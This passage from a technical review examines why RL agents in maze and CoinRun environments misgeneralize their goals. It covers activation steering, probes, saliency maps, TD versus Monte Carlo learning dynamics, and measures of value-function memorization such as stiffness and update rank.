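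The effect was much smaller when the researchers averaged over all the open squares of a maze. Action probabilities then changed by 1.26% with cheese in a random place and by 0.88% with cheese in the same place. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The effect may be smaller partly because most squares in a maze leave the agent little choice.

When the researchers set just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, in a channel that tracks the cheese, the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured success as the geometric mean of the agent's probability, at each step, of staying on the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Over 20 steps, that difference makes the direct path about four times as likely. Moving the real cheese worked better still,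 so the network must also track it in other ways.

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations during play made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector instead did not make the agent seek cheese more. Adding a similar vector for the corner drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away.

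The agent went to the cheese location indicated by the substituted activations when it was near the top-right corner, but usually ignored it when it was far away. So this encoder represented the cheese, but later layers often failed to use that information outside the familiar region.

Some of those later layers belong to the encoder that the actor and critic share, because the cheese-tracking channels lie in the middle of it. Value gradients therefore also trained these shared layers and could have contributed to the neglect of distant cheese, even though the encoder still represented it.

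This network is also an easy case for finding a representation of the goal, because it had to locate the cheese within the 5×5 region to collect its reward reliably. The networks trained with a 1×1 or 2×2 region never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares, and Mini and colleagues left them out of this analysis. The 1×1 network is the closest counterpart to the standard CoinRun agent, because its cheese was always in the same corner. Crowding out is most plausible in the 1×1 network, and we cannot tell from the 5×5 network whether it happened there.

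Another feature of the 5×5 network, channel 121, indicated the way to the cheese in training but more often indicated the way to the corner in new mazes. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined decision squares at which the channel's total activation was high. In mazes like those in training, the path to the cheese almost always led up from these squares, and the agent went up. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went up in 95% of cases, but up was the way to the cheese in only 39% and the way to the corner in 61%. The post suggests that various parts of the network push toward the cheese or the corner, and that the agent follows the stronger total push.

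### What saliency maps and probes can show

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) used probes on an agent trained on the ordinary Maze game, where the cheese can be anywhere. The probes had to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese in one particular square from 2,000 mazes without cheese. The table shows their F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that were correct with the share of mazes with cheese that the probe detected.

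| Part of the network | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Outputs of the residual blocks | 99.9–100% |
| Fully connected layer | 68.4% |
| Policy output | 81.2% |
| Value output | 2.7% |

The probe scores are poor evidence that the actor keeps the information about the cheese and the critic discards it, because they partly reflect how well the probes worked. With equal numbers of both kinds of maze, a probe that always reports cheese scores 67%. A score of 2.7% means that the probe almost never detected the cheese, which could be due to a poor fit. The fully connected layer also scores lower than the policy output, although the network computes the policy output from that layer and cannot add information in doing so.

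High probe accuracy can also be misleading. *Searching for Goals* trained an agent on Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and used probes on its activations to predict which of several goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observations, which suggests that the agent's activations added nothing to the prediction. Steering the agent along the probes' directions also did not change its goals. A probe that finds the coin in a CoinRun encoder would need the same comparison with a probe trained on raw observations, since the coin is already in the pixels.

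Saliency maps based on pixel gradients can also miss objects that a prediction depends on. If both the coin and the wall are in view, the "either one" critic from the table above still predicts 10 when one of them fades slightly. The map would therefore highlight neither, although the prediction depends on at least one being there. Integrated gradients would give each object half of the credit. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes saliency maps in this field as primarily an exploratory tool. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one useful check is to randomize the network's layers one after another and recompute the map each time. A map that hardly changes does not depend on what the network has learned.

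Edits such as the cheese vector avoid some of these problems because they measure a change in behaviour. But all the CoinRun and maze networks above were trained with a value loss on a shared encoder, so they cannot show which features the value loss caused. Brown and Young do not show this either, because they computed their model's variables by simulating training instead of reading them from the networks.

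Researchers could adapt the cheese-vector method to CoinRun agents trained with and without value gradients in the actor's encoder. They would compare each agent's activations for the same screen from the middle of a level, with and without a coin. The size of the difference, relative to the layer's usual variation, would show how strongly the encoder represents a coin away from the wall. Removing the difference from the activations during play would show whether the actor uses that representation.

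## Theory of how value targets shape an encoder

Researchers can also study the value loss theoretically, by starting from a value target and working out which features it favors and how quickly a network learns them.

### Why values need more information than actions

Raileanu and Fergus compare the openings of two Ninja levels. The right action is the same in both, but one level takes 24 steps and the other 50, so with a discount factor of 0.999 their values are about 9.76 and 9.51. The general argument is that an agent that sees only part of a level can still choose the right action in a level it has never played, but it cannot predict its return there.

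Advantages hardly depend on which level the agent is in. If the agent stands still for one step, its return is multiplied by $\gamma$, which lowers it by 0.00976 in the short level and 0.00951 in the long one. The starting states of the two levels therefore differ by 0.25 in value but by only 0.00025 in the advantage of waiting. Raileanu and Fergus say they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages should generalize better, and this arithmetic covers only the simplest case, an agent that always reaches the goal.

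The asymmetry holds for any value target, bootstrapped or not. Monte Carlo targets, TD targets and $\lambda$-returns all have the same solution, the true value function $V^\pi$, so a critic that reaches it must distinguish the two levels.

During training, however, the targets differ in how strongly they train the critic to separate the two levels. Suppose the first 20 screens of the levels look alike and the critic still gives matching screens the same value. The Monte Carlo targets for the two first screens differ by 0.25 from the start. The TD target for a first screen is $\gamma$ times the prediction for the second screen, so it is the same in both levels. The TD targets initially differ only on the last shared screen, and the difference then moves back one screen at a time as the critic learns to separate the levels. With $\lambda$-returns at $\lambda = 0.95$, the targets for the first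 screens differ by $0.95^{19} \approx 38\%$ of the Monte Carlo difference, or about 0.09.

### What temporal-difference learning corrects first

Lyle and colleagues derived their comparison of TD and Monte Carlo learning for a critic that stores a separate number for each state. The policy is fixed, and the transition matrix $P$ gives the probabilities of moving between states in one step. If $V$ lists a value for each state, $PV$ lists the average value one step after each state. If $R$ lists the average rewards, the true values satisfy $V^\pi = R + \gamma P V^\pi$.

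When the critic learns in many small steps, we can treat training time $t$ as continuous. Each value then moves toward its target:

$$\text{Monte Carlo:}\quad \frac{dV}{dt} = V^\pi - V \qquad\qquad \text{TD:}\quad \frac{dV}{dt} = R + \gamma P V - V$$

Let $e = V - V^\pi$ be the error. Replacing $R$ by $V^\pi - \gamma P V^\pi$ gives

$$\text{Monte Carlo:}\quad \frac{de}{dt} = -e \qquad\qquad \text{TD:}\quad \frac{de}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,e$$

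An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values $v$ that $P$ only rescales: $Pv = \mu v$. If any error can be written as a combination of eigenvectors, each component of the error shrinks independently of the others. The component with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks as $e^{-(1-\gamma\mu)t}$ under TD, while every component shrinks as $e^{-t}$ under Monte Carlo learning.

The eigenvalue measures how smooth a pattern is along the agent's path. A pattern with $\mu = 1$ has the same value everywhere. With $\mu = 0$, the pattern's expected value one step later is zero, whatever the current state. With a negative $\mu$, the pattern tends to change sign at every step. The table shows the speeds for $\gamma = 0.99$.

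| Component of the error | Rate | Error left at $t = 1$ | Time until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD, $\mu = 1$ | 0.01 | 99% | 461 |
| TD, $\mu = 0$ | 1 | 37% | 4.6 |
| TD, $\mu = -0.5$ | 1.495 | 22% | 3.1 |
| Monte Carlo, any $\mu$ | 1 | 37% | 4.6 |

TD is slow on smooth patterns because its targets contain most of the same error as its predictions. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the critic is too low by 1 in every state, each target is too low by 0.99, so it differs from the prediction by only 0.01.

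For example, an agent moves between two rooms, changing rooms with probability 0.75 at each step. The pattern in which both rooms have equal values has eigenvalue $\mu = 1$, and the pattern in which they have opposite values has $\mu = -0.5$. The true values are 10 and 6, and the critic starts at zero. At $t = 1$, the Monte Carlo estimates are 6.3 and 3.8, while the TD estimates are 1.6 and −1.5. TD learning has captured most of the difference between the rooms but hardly any of their average. Early in training, a TD critic therefore fits a rougher function than the true one.

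### The same calculation for λ-returns

Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis, gives the dynamics for $\lambda$-returns in matrix form. The rate for each eigenvector and the numbers below are our own calculation. A $\lambda$-return adds up the one-step errors of later states with weights $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, so

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda P)^k (I - \gamma P)\,e = -(I - \gamma\lambda P)^{-1}(I - \gamma P)\,e,$$

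and a component with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks at the rate

$$\frac{1-\gamma\mu}{1-\gamma\lambda\mu}.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the TD rate, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the Monte Carlo rate of 1. The CoinRun settings, $\gamma = 0.999$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, give the following rates.

| $\mu$ | One-step TD | λ-return | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.18 | 1 |
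| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 1.03 | 1 |

The fastest rate is about 50 times the slowest, down from about 2,000 times under one-step TD. PPO's critic still learns the smoothest patterns late, but it learns the other patterns much more like a Monte Carlo critic does.

Even a ratio of 50 is probably too high for CoinRun, because a pattern with $\mu = 1$ exists only if the game never ends. If every step had a 1% chance of ending the episode, a constant pattern would have $\mu = 0.99$, and the ratio would be less than 6 with $\lambda$-returns and about 180 under one-step TD.

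Training is also long enough for the critic to learn the slow patterns. PPO keeps its targets fixed within a round, and if the critic fitted them perfectly each time, the error in the $\mu = 1$ pattern would halve every 35 rounds with $\lambda$-returns and every 693 rounds with one-step TD. At the batch size that Cobbe and colleagues used, the 200 million steps of the CoinRun experiment come to about 3,050 rounds. Bootstrapping mainly changes the order in which the critic learns the patterns, so it can have a lasting effect only if what the encoder learns early shapes what it learns later.

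### From a table to an encoder

To include an encoder, Lyle writes the critic's predictions as $V = \Phi w$, where $\Phi$ lists the features of every state and $w$ holds the weights of the output layer. With a learning rate $\alpha$, TD learning changes the features by

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt} = \alpha\,\delta\,w^{\top}, \qquad \delta = R + \gamma P V - V.$$

Each update changes every feature in proportion to $\delta$, the pattern of TD errors, so the encoder learns to represent the errors the critic is currently correcting. At the start of training, when predictions are near zero, this pattern is roughly the reward, which in CoinRun is nonzero only in the last state before the coin. With Monte Carlo targets, the pattern is instead the whole value function, so the features change in every state from the first update.

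This model lets each state's features vary independently, unlike a real encoder, yet its behaviour is still hard to predict. Lyle could prove how the features evolve only for many output heads with fixed weights. In a simulated four-room gridworld with no reward, where the output weights could also change, one feature first resembled a smooth eigenvector and later became the roughest one. A table-based critic learns in the opposite order, and Lyle leaves the explanation to future work.

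Lyle and colleagues also describe a second-order effect, which comes from the size of the update steps. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on a loss $L$ behaves approximately as if it took infinitely small steps on

$$L + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L \rVert^2.$$

The extra term pushes training toward flat regions of the loss, where a noisy step raises the loss only slightly. (The conference paper prints this term with the wrong sign; the sign is correct in the thesis.) In TD learning, each update also changes the targets, which partly cancels the penalty for smooth patterns.

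A preference for flat regions still allows a network to generalize, but the network tends to generalize less when it has to fit jagged targets in such a region, as it does early in TD learning. Suppose the value of one state has to rise while that of its neighbour has to fall. An update that moves both in the same direction corrects one and makes the other less accurate. A network can avoid this by learning features that separate the two states, so that updating one doesn't change the other. It then behaves more like a lookup table, and what it learns in one state carries over less to others.

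Lyle concedes that this effect is difficult to work out exactly for a deep network, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. In one, researchers trained networks on rapidly oscillating functions and then on an ordinary value function. The networks that started with the fastest-oscillating functions later interpolated badly between the training states, so early targets can affect how a network generalizes even after the targets change. The researchers also found that networks trained on Atari games with frequent rewards generalized less between states than untrained networks, as measured by update rank.

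Another simulation varied the length of the return directly, fitting a smooth function to $n$-step returns, which use $n$ real rewards before bootstrapping, on randomly generated graphs. Training on more states improved predictions for unseen states when $n$ was large but not when it was small, because the small-$n$ targets contained too little information about the overall shape of the value function.

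### Memorizing levels and memorizing states

Lyle and colleagues cite Raileanu and Fergus and present their own analysis as explaining the same overfitting. But the two papers describe different phenomena, which bootstrapping should affect in opposite ways.

In the Ninja example, the critic memorizes whether a whole level is short or long. Because the agent never changes levels during an episode, a pattern that is +1 throughout one level and −1 throughout another is as smooth along the agent's path as a constant. It also has the same eigenvalue as a constant if episodes in the two levels are equally likely to end at each step. TD should learn differences between levels last, while Monte Carlo learning picks them up immediately. The calculation with the 20 shared screens is consistent with this.

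The rough patterns that TD learns first are differences between successive states, and many of these carry over to new levels. A saw just ahead sharply lowers the value in any level, so a feature that detects saws is useful in every level that has them. Learning these patterns early becomes memorization only if the encoder fits them using details specific to individual states.

Comparing added Monte Carlo values with added TD values can therefore help distinguish two explanations. If memorizing levels makes agents run past the coin, Monte Carlo targets should do at least as much harm as TD targets, and do it earlier in training. If the cause is poor generalization between neighbouring states, TD targets should do more harm.

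### Does TD learn "run right" too late to matter?

An agent gets steadily closer to the end of a level as it moves right. Raileanu and Fergus found that the value predicted by a PPO critic trained on 200 Ninja levels rose almost linearly over an episode. TD should learn such a smooth pattern late, which seems to count against TD as the source of "run right".

The objection is weaker than it seems because it applies equally to seeking the coin. As in the corridor example, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end form the same pattern in training, so TD learns both at the same speed. Smoothness along the path cannot explain why an agent prefers one to the other, because the coin and the end differ only in their pixels and $P$ contains no information about pixels.

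The critic's delay in learning smooth patterns also does little harm to the actor. The average one-step error contains each component of the critic's error multiplied by $1-\gamma\mu$, and the same factor sets how fast TD learns that component, so the patterns that TD learns last distort the advantages least. The actor can also use its own loss to learn to run right, without waiting for the critic.

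The best reply concerns the end of the episode, where the value is close to 10 just before the agent reaches the coin and the episode then ends. This is the sharpest change in value in an ordinary successful run, and the eigenvector analysis works poorly there because an agent that runs straight to the coin never returns to an earlier state. The transition matrix of such a one-way path has only the eigenvalue 0 and a single eigenvector, which is not enough to express an arbitrary error. Lyle's thesis covers such matrices only briefly, but we can solve the one-way path directly.

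Let $d$ be the number of steps to the coin, so that the true value is $10\gamma^{d-1}$. The error $d$ steps from the coin then follows

$$\frac{de_d}{dt} = -e_d + \gamma\, e_{d-1}, \qquad e_0 = 0.$$

If all predictions start at zero, the share of the error left at time $t$ is

$$e^{-t}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\frac{t^k}{k!}.$$

At $t = 10$, a TD critic retains less than 0.01% of its initial error one step from the coin, 46% ten steps away and 99.7% twenty steps away. A Monte Carlo critic retains less than 0.01% everywhere. Under TD, accurate value estimates spread backward from the coin by about one step per unit of time.

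So TD first teaches the encoder to recognize the end of a level. This requires features that respond to a narrow range of states, as another simulation by Lyle and colleagues illustrates. They arranged 50 states in a circle with a reward at one, and trained a critic on 40 of them with Monte Carlo targets. When an update to one state's predicted value also changed the predictions for distant states, the critic predicted the values of the ten untrained states better but missed the jump in value at the reward. When updates stayed local, it fitted the jump but predicted zero for the untrained states.

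In CoinRun, the screens just before the jump show both the coin and the end wall, so an encoder under pressure to recognize those screens early could use either. If it uses the wall, the result is a critic like the one Langosco and colleagues found. But the theory gives no reason to expect the wall rather than the coin, and if the encoder used the coin, TD would protect against the wrong goal. The reply also explains the critic's proxy better than the actor's, since the actor kept running right after it had passed through the wall.

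Another result limits how much the kind of target can matter. In very wide networks, features barely change during training. For such networks, Lyle and colleagues derive the prediction for a state that was not in the training set:

$$V_t(\text{new}) = V_0(\text{new}) + \kappa K^{-1}\big[V_t(\text{train}) - V_0(\text{train})\big].$$

The matrix $K$ describes how strongly an update to one training state changes the prediction for another, and $\kappa$ describes how strongly it changes the prediction for the new state. The formula doesn't depend on how the targets were built, so if a Monte Carlo critic and a TD critic start from the same weights and both reach $V^\pi$ on the same training states, they also make the same prediction for a screen with a moved coin. Bootstrapping can therefore change the result only if training stops early, the agent collects different experience, or the encoder's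 features change. The last case is the one that matters for the hypothesis about shared encoders, and the theory covers it least well.

### Value targets that break a symmetry

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proves that the form of the value targets harms generalization in one setting. The paper studies agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Methods for training these agents often use pessimistic targets, which understate the value of actions that the data do not cover. Pessimism is thought to hurt generalization, and the paper examines whether the amount of pessimism or its pattern is responsible.

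The theory concerns tasks with a symmetry. In the main example, a two-jointed robot arm has to reach the centre of a circle from a shoulder position on the edge. Rotating the whole scene does not change the best action. Training covers four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and the test covers all the others. A network learns to reproduce given action values, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value.

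They prove two results for infinitely wide networks. If the targets are the same in all the rotated training positions and the best action beats the others by a large enough margin, the agent acts optimally in the test with high probability, however pessimistic the targets are. If the targets break the symmetry, then in some tasks the agent acts optimally in training but is almost certain to fail in some test positions, even when the targets are much less pessimistic.

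The proof of the second result uses a simple task in which the agent starts somewhere on a circle and has three actions. Action 1 gives a reward and ends the episode, while actions 2 and 3 do nothing. With a reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the true values of the three actions are 10, 9.9 and 9.9 at every starting point. The targets lower some of these values by 1, in a pattern that rotates with the starting point.

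| Starting point | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (training) | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 90° (training) | 10 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 180° (training) | 10 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 270° (training) | 10 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 45° (test) | 10 | 9.4 | 10.11 |

No training target is higher than the true value, and action 1 is always the best choice. The last row shows what a network predicts if it continues the pattern between the training points. Action 3 looks better than action 1 in these predictions, so the agent chooses it. Nothing changes as a result, so the agent keeps choosing action 3 forever. A real network does not continue the pattern exactly, so the proof needs a reduction larger than 1 to guarantee the failure.

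The same effect appeared in the robot arm task with networks of ordinary size. The researchers trained 50 networks on each kind of target and tested them at 100 new angles. With pessimism set to 1, networks trained on either kind of target scored perfectly in training. In the test, those trained on symmetric targets averaged 0.99, while those trained on asymmetric targets averaged 0.68.

The Ninja openings resemble this case. They call for the same action, but their value targets differ by level, and a network that uses the background to fit the difference will extend that rule to backgrounds it has never seen. Weltevrede and colleagues did not study this situation. Their targets are fixed in advance and involve no bootstrapping, and they select actions directly from the network's value predictions. PPO does not select actions from value predictions, so any harm from fitting the value targets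 would have to come through the shared encoder.

The theorem also does not show that an agent learns a proxy goal, because repeating a useless action forever is a capability failure. It does not apply to a moved coin either, because it requires the best action to stay the same when the scene changes, and moving the coin behind the agent changes that action.

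## Measurements of memorization in networks trained on values

Researchers have measured how well a trained critic recognizes whole levels and how far it treats individual states separately. They disagree about whether training on more levels weakens or strengthens memorization. The disagreement matters for CoinRun, where agents trained on 100,000 levels still run past the coin.

### Interference, stiffness and update rank

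Suppose a critic trains on half the squared error, and let $\delta_u$ be its prediction for state $u$ minus the target. The interference between states $u$ and $v$ is the inner product of their loss gradients:

$$\rho_{u,v} = \nabla L(u)\cdot\nabla L(v) = \delta_u\,\delta_v\;\nabla V(u)\cdot\nabla V(v).$$

Interference is the dot product of the loss gradients at $u$ and $v$. If it is positive, a small gradient step that lowers the loss at $u$ also lowers it at $v$, and if it is negative, the step raises the loss at $v$. Function interference is only the factor $\nabla V(u)\cdot\nabla V(v)$, which measures whether the two value predictions move together, regardless of whether they become more accurate. Stiffness is the interference divided by the lengths of both loss gradients, so it lies between −1 and 1.

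Lyle and colleagues introduced update rank to cover many states at once. They take one training step on state $x_i$, record how the prediction for every state $x_j$ changes, go back to the original weights $\theta$, and repeat this for the other states. The changes form a matrix:

$$A_{ij} = V_{\theta_i}(x_j) - V_\theta(x_j).$$

In a lookup table, each step changes only one state's value, so the matrix has full rank. In a model with a single parameter, every step changes the predictions in the same proportions, so the rank is one. The rank for real networks is somewhere in between, and Lyle and colleagues measure it by counting only the patterns of change that are at least a tenth as strong as the strongest one.

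In a small example, a critic predicts values for three states. Each prediction is the state's own weight plus $c$ times a weight that all states share. All three predictions are too low by 1.

| Critic | Interference between two states | Stiffness | Update rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table ($c = 0$) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Weak sharing ($c = 1$) | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Strong sharing ($c = 2$) | 4 | 0.8 | 1 |
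| Shared weight only | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one prediction were too high instead, its interference and stiffness with the other two would change sign, but its function interference would stay the same. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) illustrate why the signs matter in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*. They compare successive predictions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 with 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, with no rewards and no discounting, so the TD errors have size 1 in both sequences. An update that raises all the predictions helps in every state of the rising sequence, where every prediction is too low, but in only half the states of the alternating sequence.

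### TD learning and supervised learning on the same data

Bengio and colleagues tested whether TD learning leads to less interference than supervised learning on the same data. They recorded a trained agent playing three Atari games and trained new networks on the recordings. Some networks learned fixed targets, which were the recorded returns, the trained agent's action values, or one-step targets built from those action values. Others used Q-learning, a TD method whose targets come from the network's own predictions.

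With fixed targets, an update at one state usually also reduced the loss for states up to about ten steps earlier or later. With Q-learning, this reduction was more than ten times smaller and faded faster, and with some optimizers the loss increased slightly instead.

The fixed one-step targets have the same form as TD targets, but the prediction for the next state comes from a network that has finished training. Networks trained on them behaved almost exactly like those trained directly on the action values. The narrow updates therefore seem to come from TD targets being inaccurate and constantly changing, rather than from their one-step form.

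The tenfold difference may overstate the effect, because the change in loss depends on the size of the errors as well as on the gradients. Stiffness, which measures how similar the gradients at different states are, does not depend on error size. The researchers measured it in Ms. Pac-Man for critics trained on $\lambda$-returns, and gradients at neighbouring states became more similar as $\lambda$ approached 1. PPO usually sets $\lambda$ to 0.95, so a CoinRun critic trained with PPO should memorize less than a Q-learning agent.

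Another experiment compared interference with generalization. An agent saw a small part of an image, moved its window to reveal more, and tried to name the image's class. Among TD agents trained on the same, sufficiently large number of images, those with the least function interference tended to have the largest gap between training and test scores. Ordinary image classifiers tended to show the opposite pattern.

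However, with the results for all training-set sizes combined, the negative relationship for TD was weak, and two ordinary regression tasks had a similar one. Part of the pattern may therefore come from fitting numbers with a squared error, which Monte Carlo critics also do. The pattern is evidence about value regression at least as much as about bootstrapping.

More recent work supports the idea that poor targets cause overfitting. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) reports that in small networks, larger batches lowered the TD error on training data but raised it on validation data. The researchers added a second, passive critic that learned the main critic's targets but did not affect them. Enlarging the main critic reduced the passive critic's validation error much more than enlarging the passive critic did. They conclude that the main problem is targets that generalize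 poorly. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) reproduces the harm from large batches, but describes overfitting to inaccurate targets only as a hypothesis. Both papers study methods that learn action values, so the results may not apply to PPO.

### Update rank in Atari and Procgen

Lyle and colleagues measured update rank in DQN agents learning Atari games. The rank started low and had risen considerably after 5 million frames. In games with frequent rewards, the update matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table. Agents that received no reward kept a low update rank. CoinRun gives at most one reward per level, so its critic may be less like a lookup table than the critics in Atari games with frequent rewards.

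They also trained agents on 10 levels of each Procgen game, using either PPO with a shared encoder or Raileanu and Fergus's DAAC, in which a separate network learns values and the actor's network predicts advantages. The DAAC critic had the highest update rank early in training in every game, and often until the end. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, the actor had a much lower update rank early on when it received no value gradients.

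The comparison between the two actors is the most relevant here because it suggests that value gradients make a shared encoder treat states more separately. Comparing actors with critics is less reliable because a critic's matrix contains changes in value, which can be positive or negative, while an actor's contains only the sizes of the changes in its action probabilities. Dropping the signs can lower the rank by itself. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) has rank two, but without the minus sign it has rank one.

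It is also unclear whether bootstrapping explains the DAAC critic's high rank. Lyle and colleagues say this critic receives only TD gradients, but Raileanu and Fergus describe its targets as Monte Carlo. If the code does use Monte Carlo targets, the high rank comes from value regression without bootstrapping.

How much a network memorizes also depends on the quantity it predicts. Lyle and colleagues trained new networks on the outputs of finished Atari agents. The networks that learned advantages had a much lower update rank than those that learned action values, which supports Raileanu and Fergus's choice of advantages as a training signal for the actor.

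### Recognizing levels

Garcin and colleagues use mutual information to measure how well a network's features identify the level it is in, which none of the measures above does. With four equally common levels, features that identify the level exactly carry $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ nats of information. Features that only separate two of the levels from the other two carry 0.69, and features that are equally common in every level carry none.

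Some information about the level is unavoidable, even without memorization. In the paper's assembly-line example, an actor needs to know only whether the current part is defective. Suppose 10% of parts are defective in one level and 50% in another. Seeing a defective part then makes the second level more likely, so this feature alone carries about 0.10 nats of information about the level, out of a possible 0.69.

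Raileanu and Fergus looked in the critic's predictions for signs that it recognized individual levels. They trained PPO agents with shared encoders on 200 to 10,000 levels, for 25 million steps each. In most games, agents trained on more levels had higher test scores but also a higher value loss at the end of training. Their explanation is that an accurate critic has to memorize levels, which it can do for 200 levels but not for 10,000.

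Their other measurements support this. In a CoinRun level, as in Ninja, the value predicted by an agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly over the episode, but the value predicted by an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, they also compared predictions for the opening screens of 200 levels that were in every agent's training set. These predictions generally varied less when the agent had trained on more levels, as one would expect if the agent no longer recognized each level from its first screen.

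The correlation between value loss and test score does not show that memorizing values harms the actor. Training on more levels makes values harder to memorize and also gives the actor more varied experience, so it could raise both even if neither affected the other. Garcin and colleagues also note that earlier findings appear to conflict. Some studies found that generalization improves when the actor's features contain more information about value, while Raileanu and Fergus's correlation suggests the opposite.

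### Why stiffness falls as levels are added

In *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Moon, Lee and Song reach the opposite conclusion, that training on more levels increases memorization. They trained agents on 1 to 200 levels of each Procgen game for 8 million steps, using phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO with a separate value network. They then calculated the value network's average stiffness over all pairs of states in samples of 16,384. Stiffness fell in most games as the number of levels grew, which they interpret as a sign of more memorization. They reason that with a fixed number of steps, the value network gets less data per level and has to rely more on memorizing it.

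The two studies overlap only at 200 levels and measure different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. A critic can fail to recognize 10,000 levels and still transfer little of what it learns about one state to other states.

Falling stiffness may not mean more memorization. With $n$ equally common levels, only $1/n$ of state pairs come from the same level. If stiffness is always 0.5 within a level and 0.1 between levels, the average is 0.5 for one level and about 0.10 for 200 levels, even though the critic generalizes the same way in both cases.

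Another problem is that stiffness depends on the signs of the errors. For a squared error, stiffness is the cosine similarity of the two value gradients, multiplied by −1 if one prediction is too high and the other too low. The opening screens of the two Ninja levels have values of about 9.76 and 9.51. A critic that treats the screens as identical predicts about 9.635 for both, which is too low for one level and too high for the other. Its value gradients are the same for both screens, so its stiffness is −1, the lowest possible, even though it has not memorized either level. If it learned to tell the levels apart, its stiffness could rise.

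Moon and colleagues compared PPG with their own method, which updates the critic less often and on more data. Their critic had higher stiffness than PPG's at every number of levels in 12 of the 16 games, and they conclude that it memorizes less. But they found that its predictions were too low early in training. When most errors have the same sign, stiffness is higher even if the value gradients are no more alike, so this bias could also affect the comparison.

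Measuring function interference separately for pairs within a level and pairs from different levels would avoid both problems. If interference between levels also fell as the number of levels grew, Moon and colleagues' interpretation would be much stronger.

### When knowing the level helps

A critic that recognizes levels need not harm the agent. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave the current level's number to the critic but not to the actor. Across all 16 Procgen games, their best version raised the combined score on unseen levels by 40.8% compared with a critic that did not receive the number.

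They explain this with a choice between three actions. The actions give rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in an easy environment, and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 in a hard one. If the agent chooses at random and both environments are equally common, the average reward is 0.5. A critic that cannot distinguish the environments uses 0.5 as its baseline in both, so even the worst action in the easy environment scores above the baseline and even the best action in the hard one scores below it. A critic that can distinguish them uses baselines of 0.8 and 0.2, so the best action in each environment scores above the baseline and the worst scores below it.

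Level-specific value predictions can improve the advantages used to train the actor. The result does not settle whether it is harmful for a shared encoder to learn level-specific features from images, because a critic that receives the level's number has less need for such features.

This suggests a test for CoinRun in which agents are trained with a shared encoder, only some of their critics are given the level's number, and the coin is then moved. Both groups would still learn values, but there would be less pressure on the encoder to memorize levels in the group with the number. If agents in that group sought the coin more often than equally skilled agents in the other, reduced memorization would be a likely cause, although more accurate advantage estimates could also contribute. Some pressure to memorize would remain, because the critic would still have to infer the agent's position in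 the level.

### CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels

Level recognition should be weak in the CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues. These agents trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, or about 2,000 steps per level. Raileanu and Fergus's agents had 125,000 steps per level when they trained on 200 levels and 2,500 when they trained on 10,000, where their predictions no longer tracked the remaining steps. The CoinRun agents therefore had about as many steps per level as the 10,000-level agents, and ten times as many levels to memorize. Hilton and colleagues found that features became much more interpretable at 100,000 levels, which also suggests that level recognition was weak.

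The agents still ran past the coin when trained on 100,000 levels. If memorizing levels caused the wrong goal, the problem should shrink as the number of levels grows, so this result counts against that hypothesis. The evidence is indirect because it comes from other agents. A more direct test would train CoinRun agents on different numbers of levels, measure how well their encoders identify the level, and compare how often equally skilled agents seek a moved coin.

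It is harder to say how much an update on one state affects others in these agents. If the trend that Moon and colleagues found continued from 200 to 100,000 levels, this effect, called stiffness, would be very low. But that means extrapolating to 500 times as many levels, and their critic did not share its encoder with the actor. Lyle and colleagues trained their Procgen agents on only 10 levels, which is even further from the number in the CoinRun experiment.

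The CoinRun critic predicts high values at the end wall even without a coin in view. Such screens did not occur in training, so the critic could not have stored values for them. It must have learned something about end walls that carries over from one level to another, which suggests that it does not work like a lookup table. The critic could still memorize finer differences between states, but its main error comes from a feature that generalizes too well.

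Researchers cannot identify the goal from any of these measures if they calculate them only on training levels. In the corridor example, the coin critic and the wall critic apply the same function to distances that are equal in training, so their interference, stiffness and update rank are also equal there.

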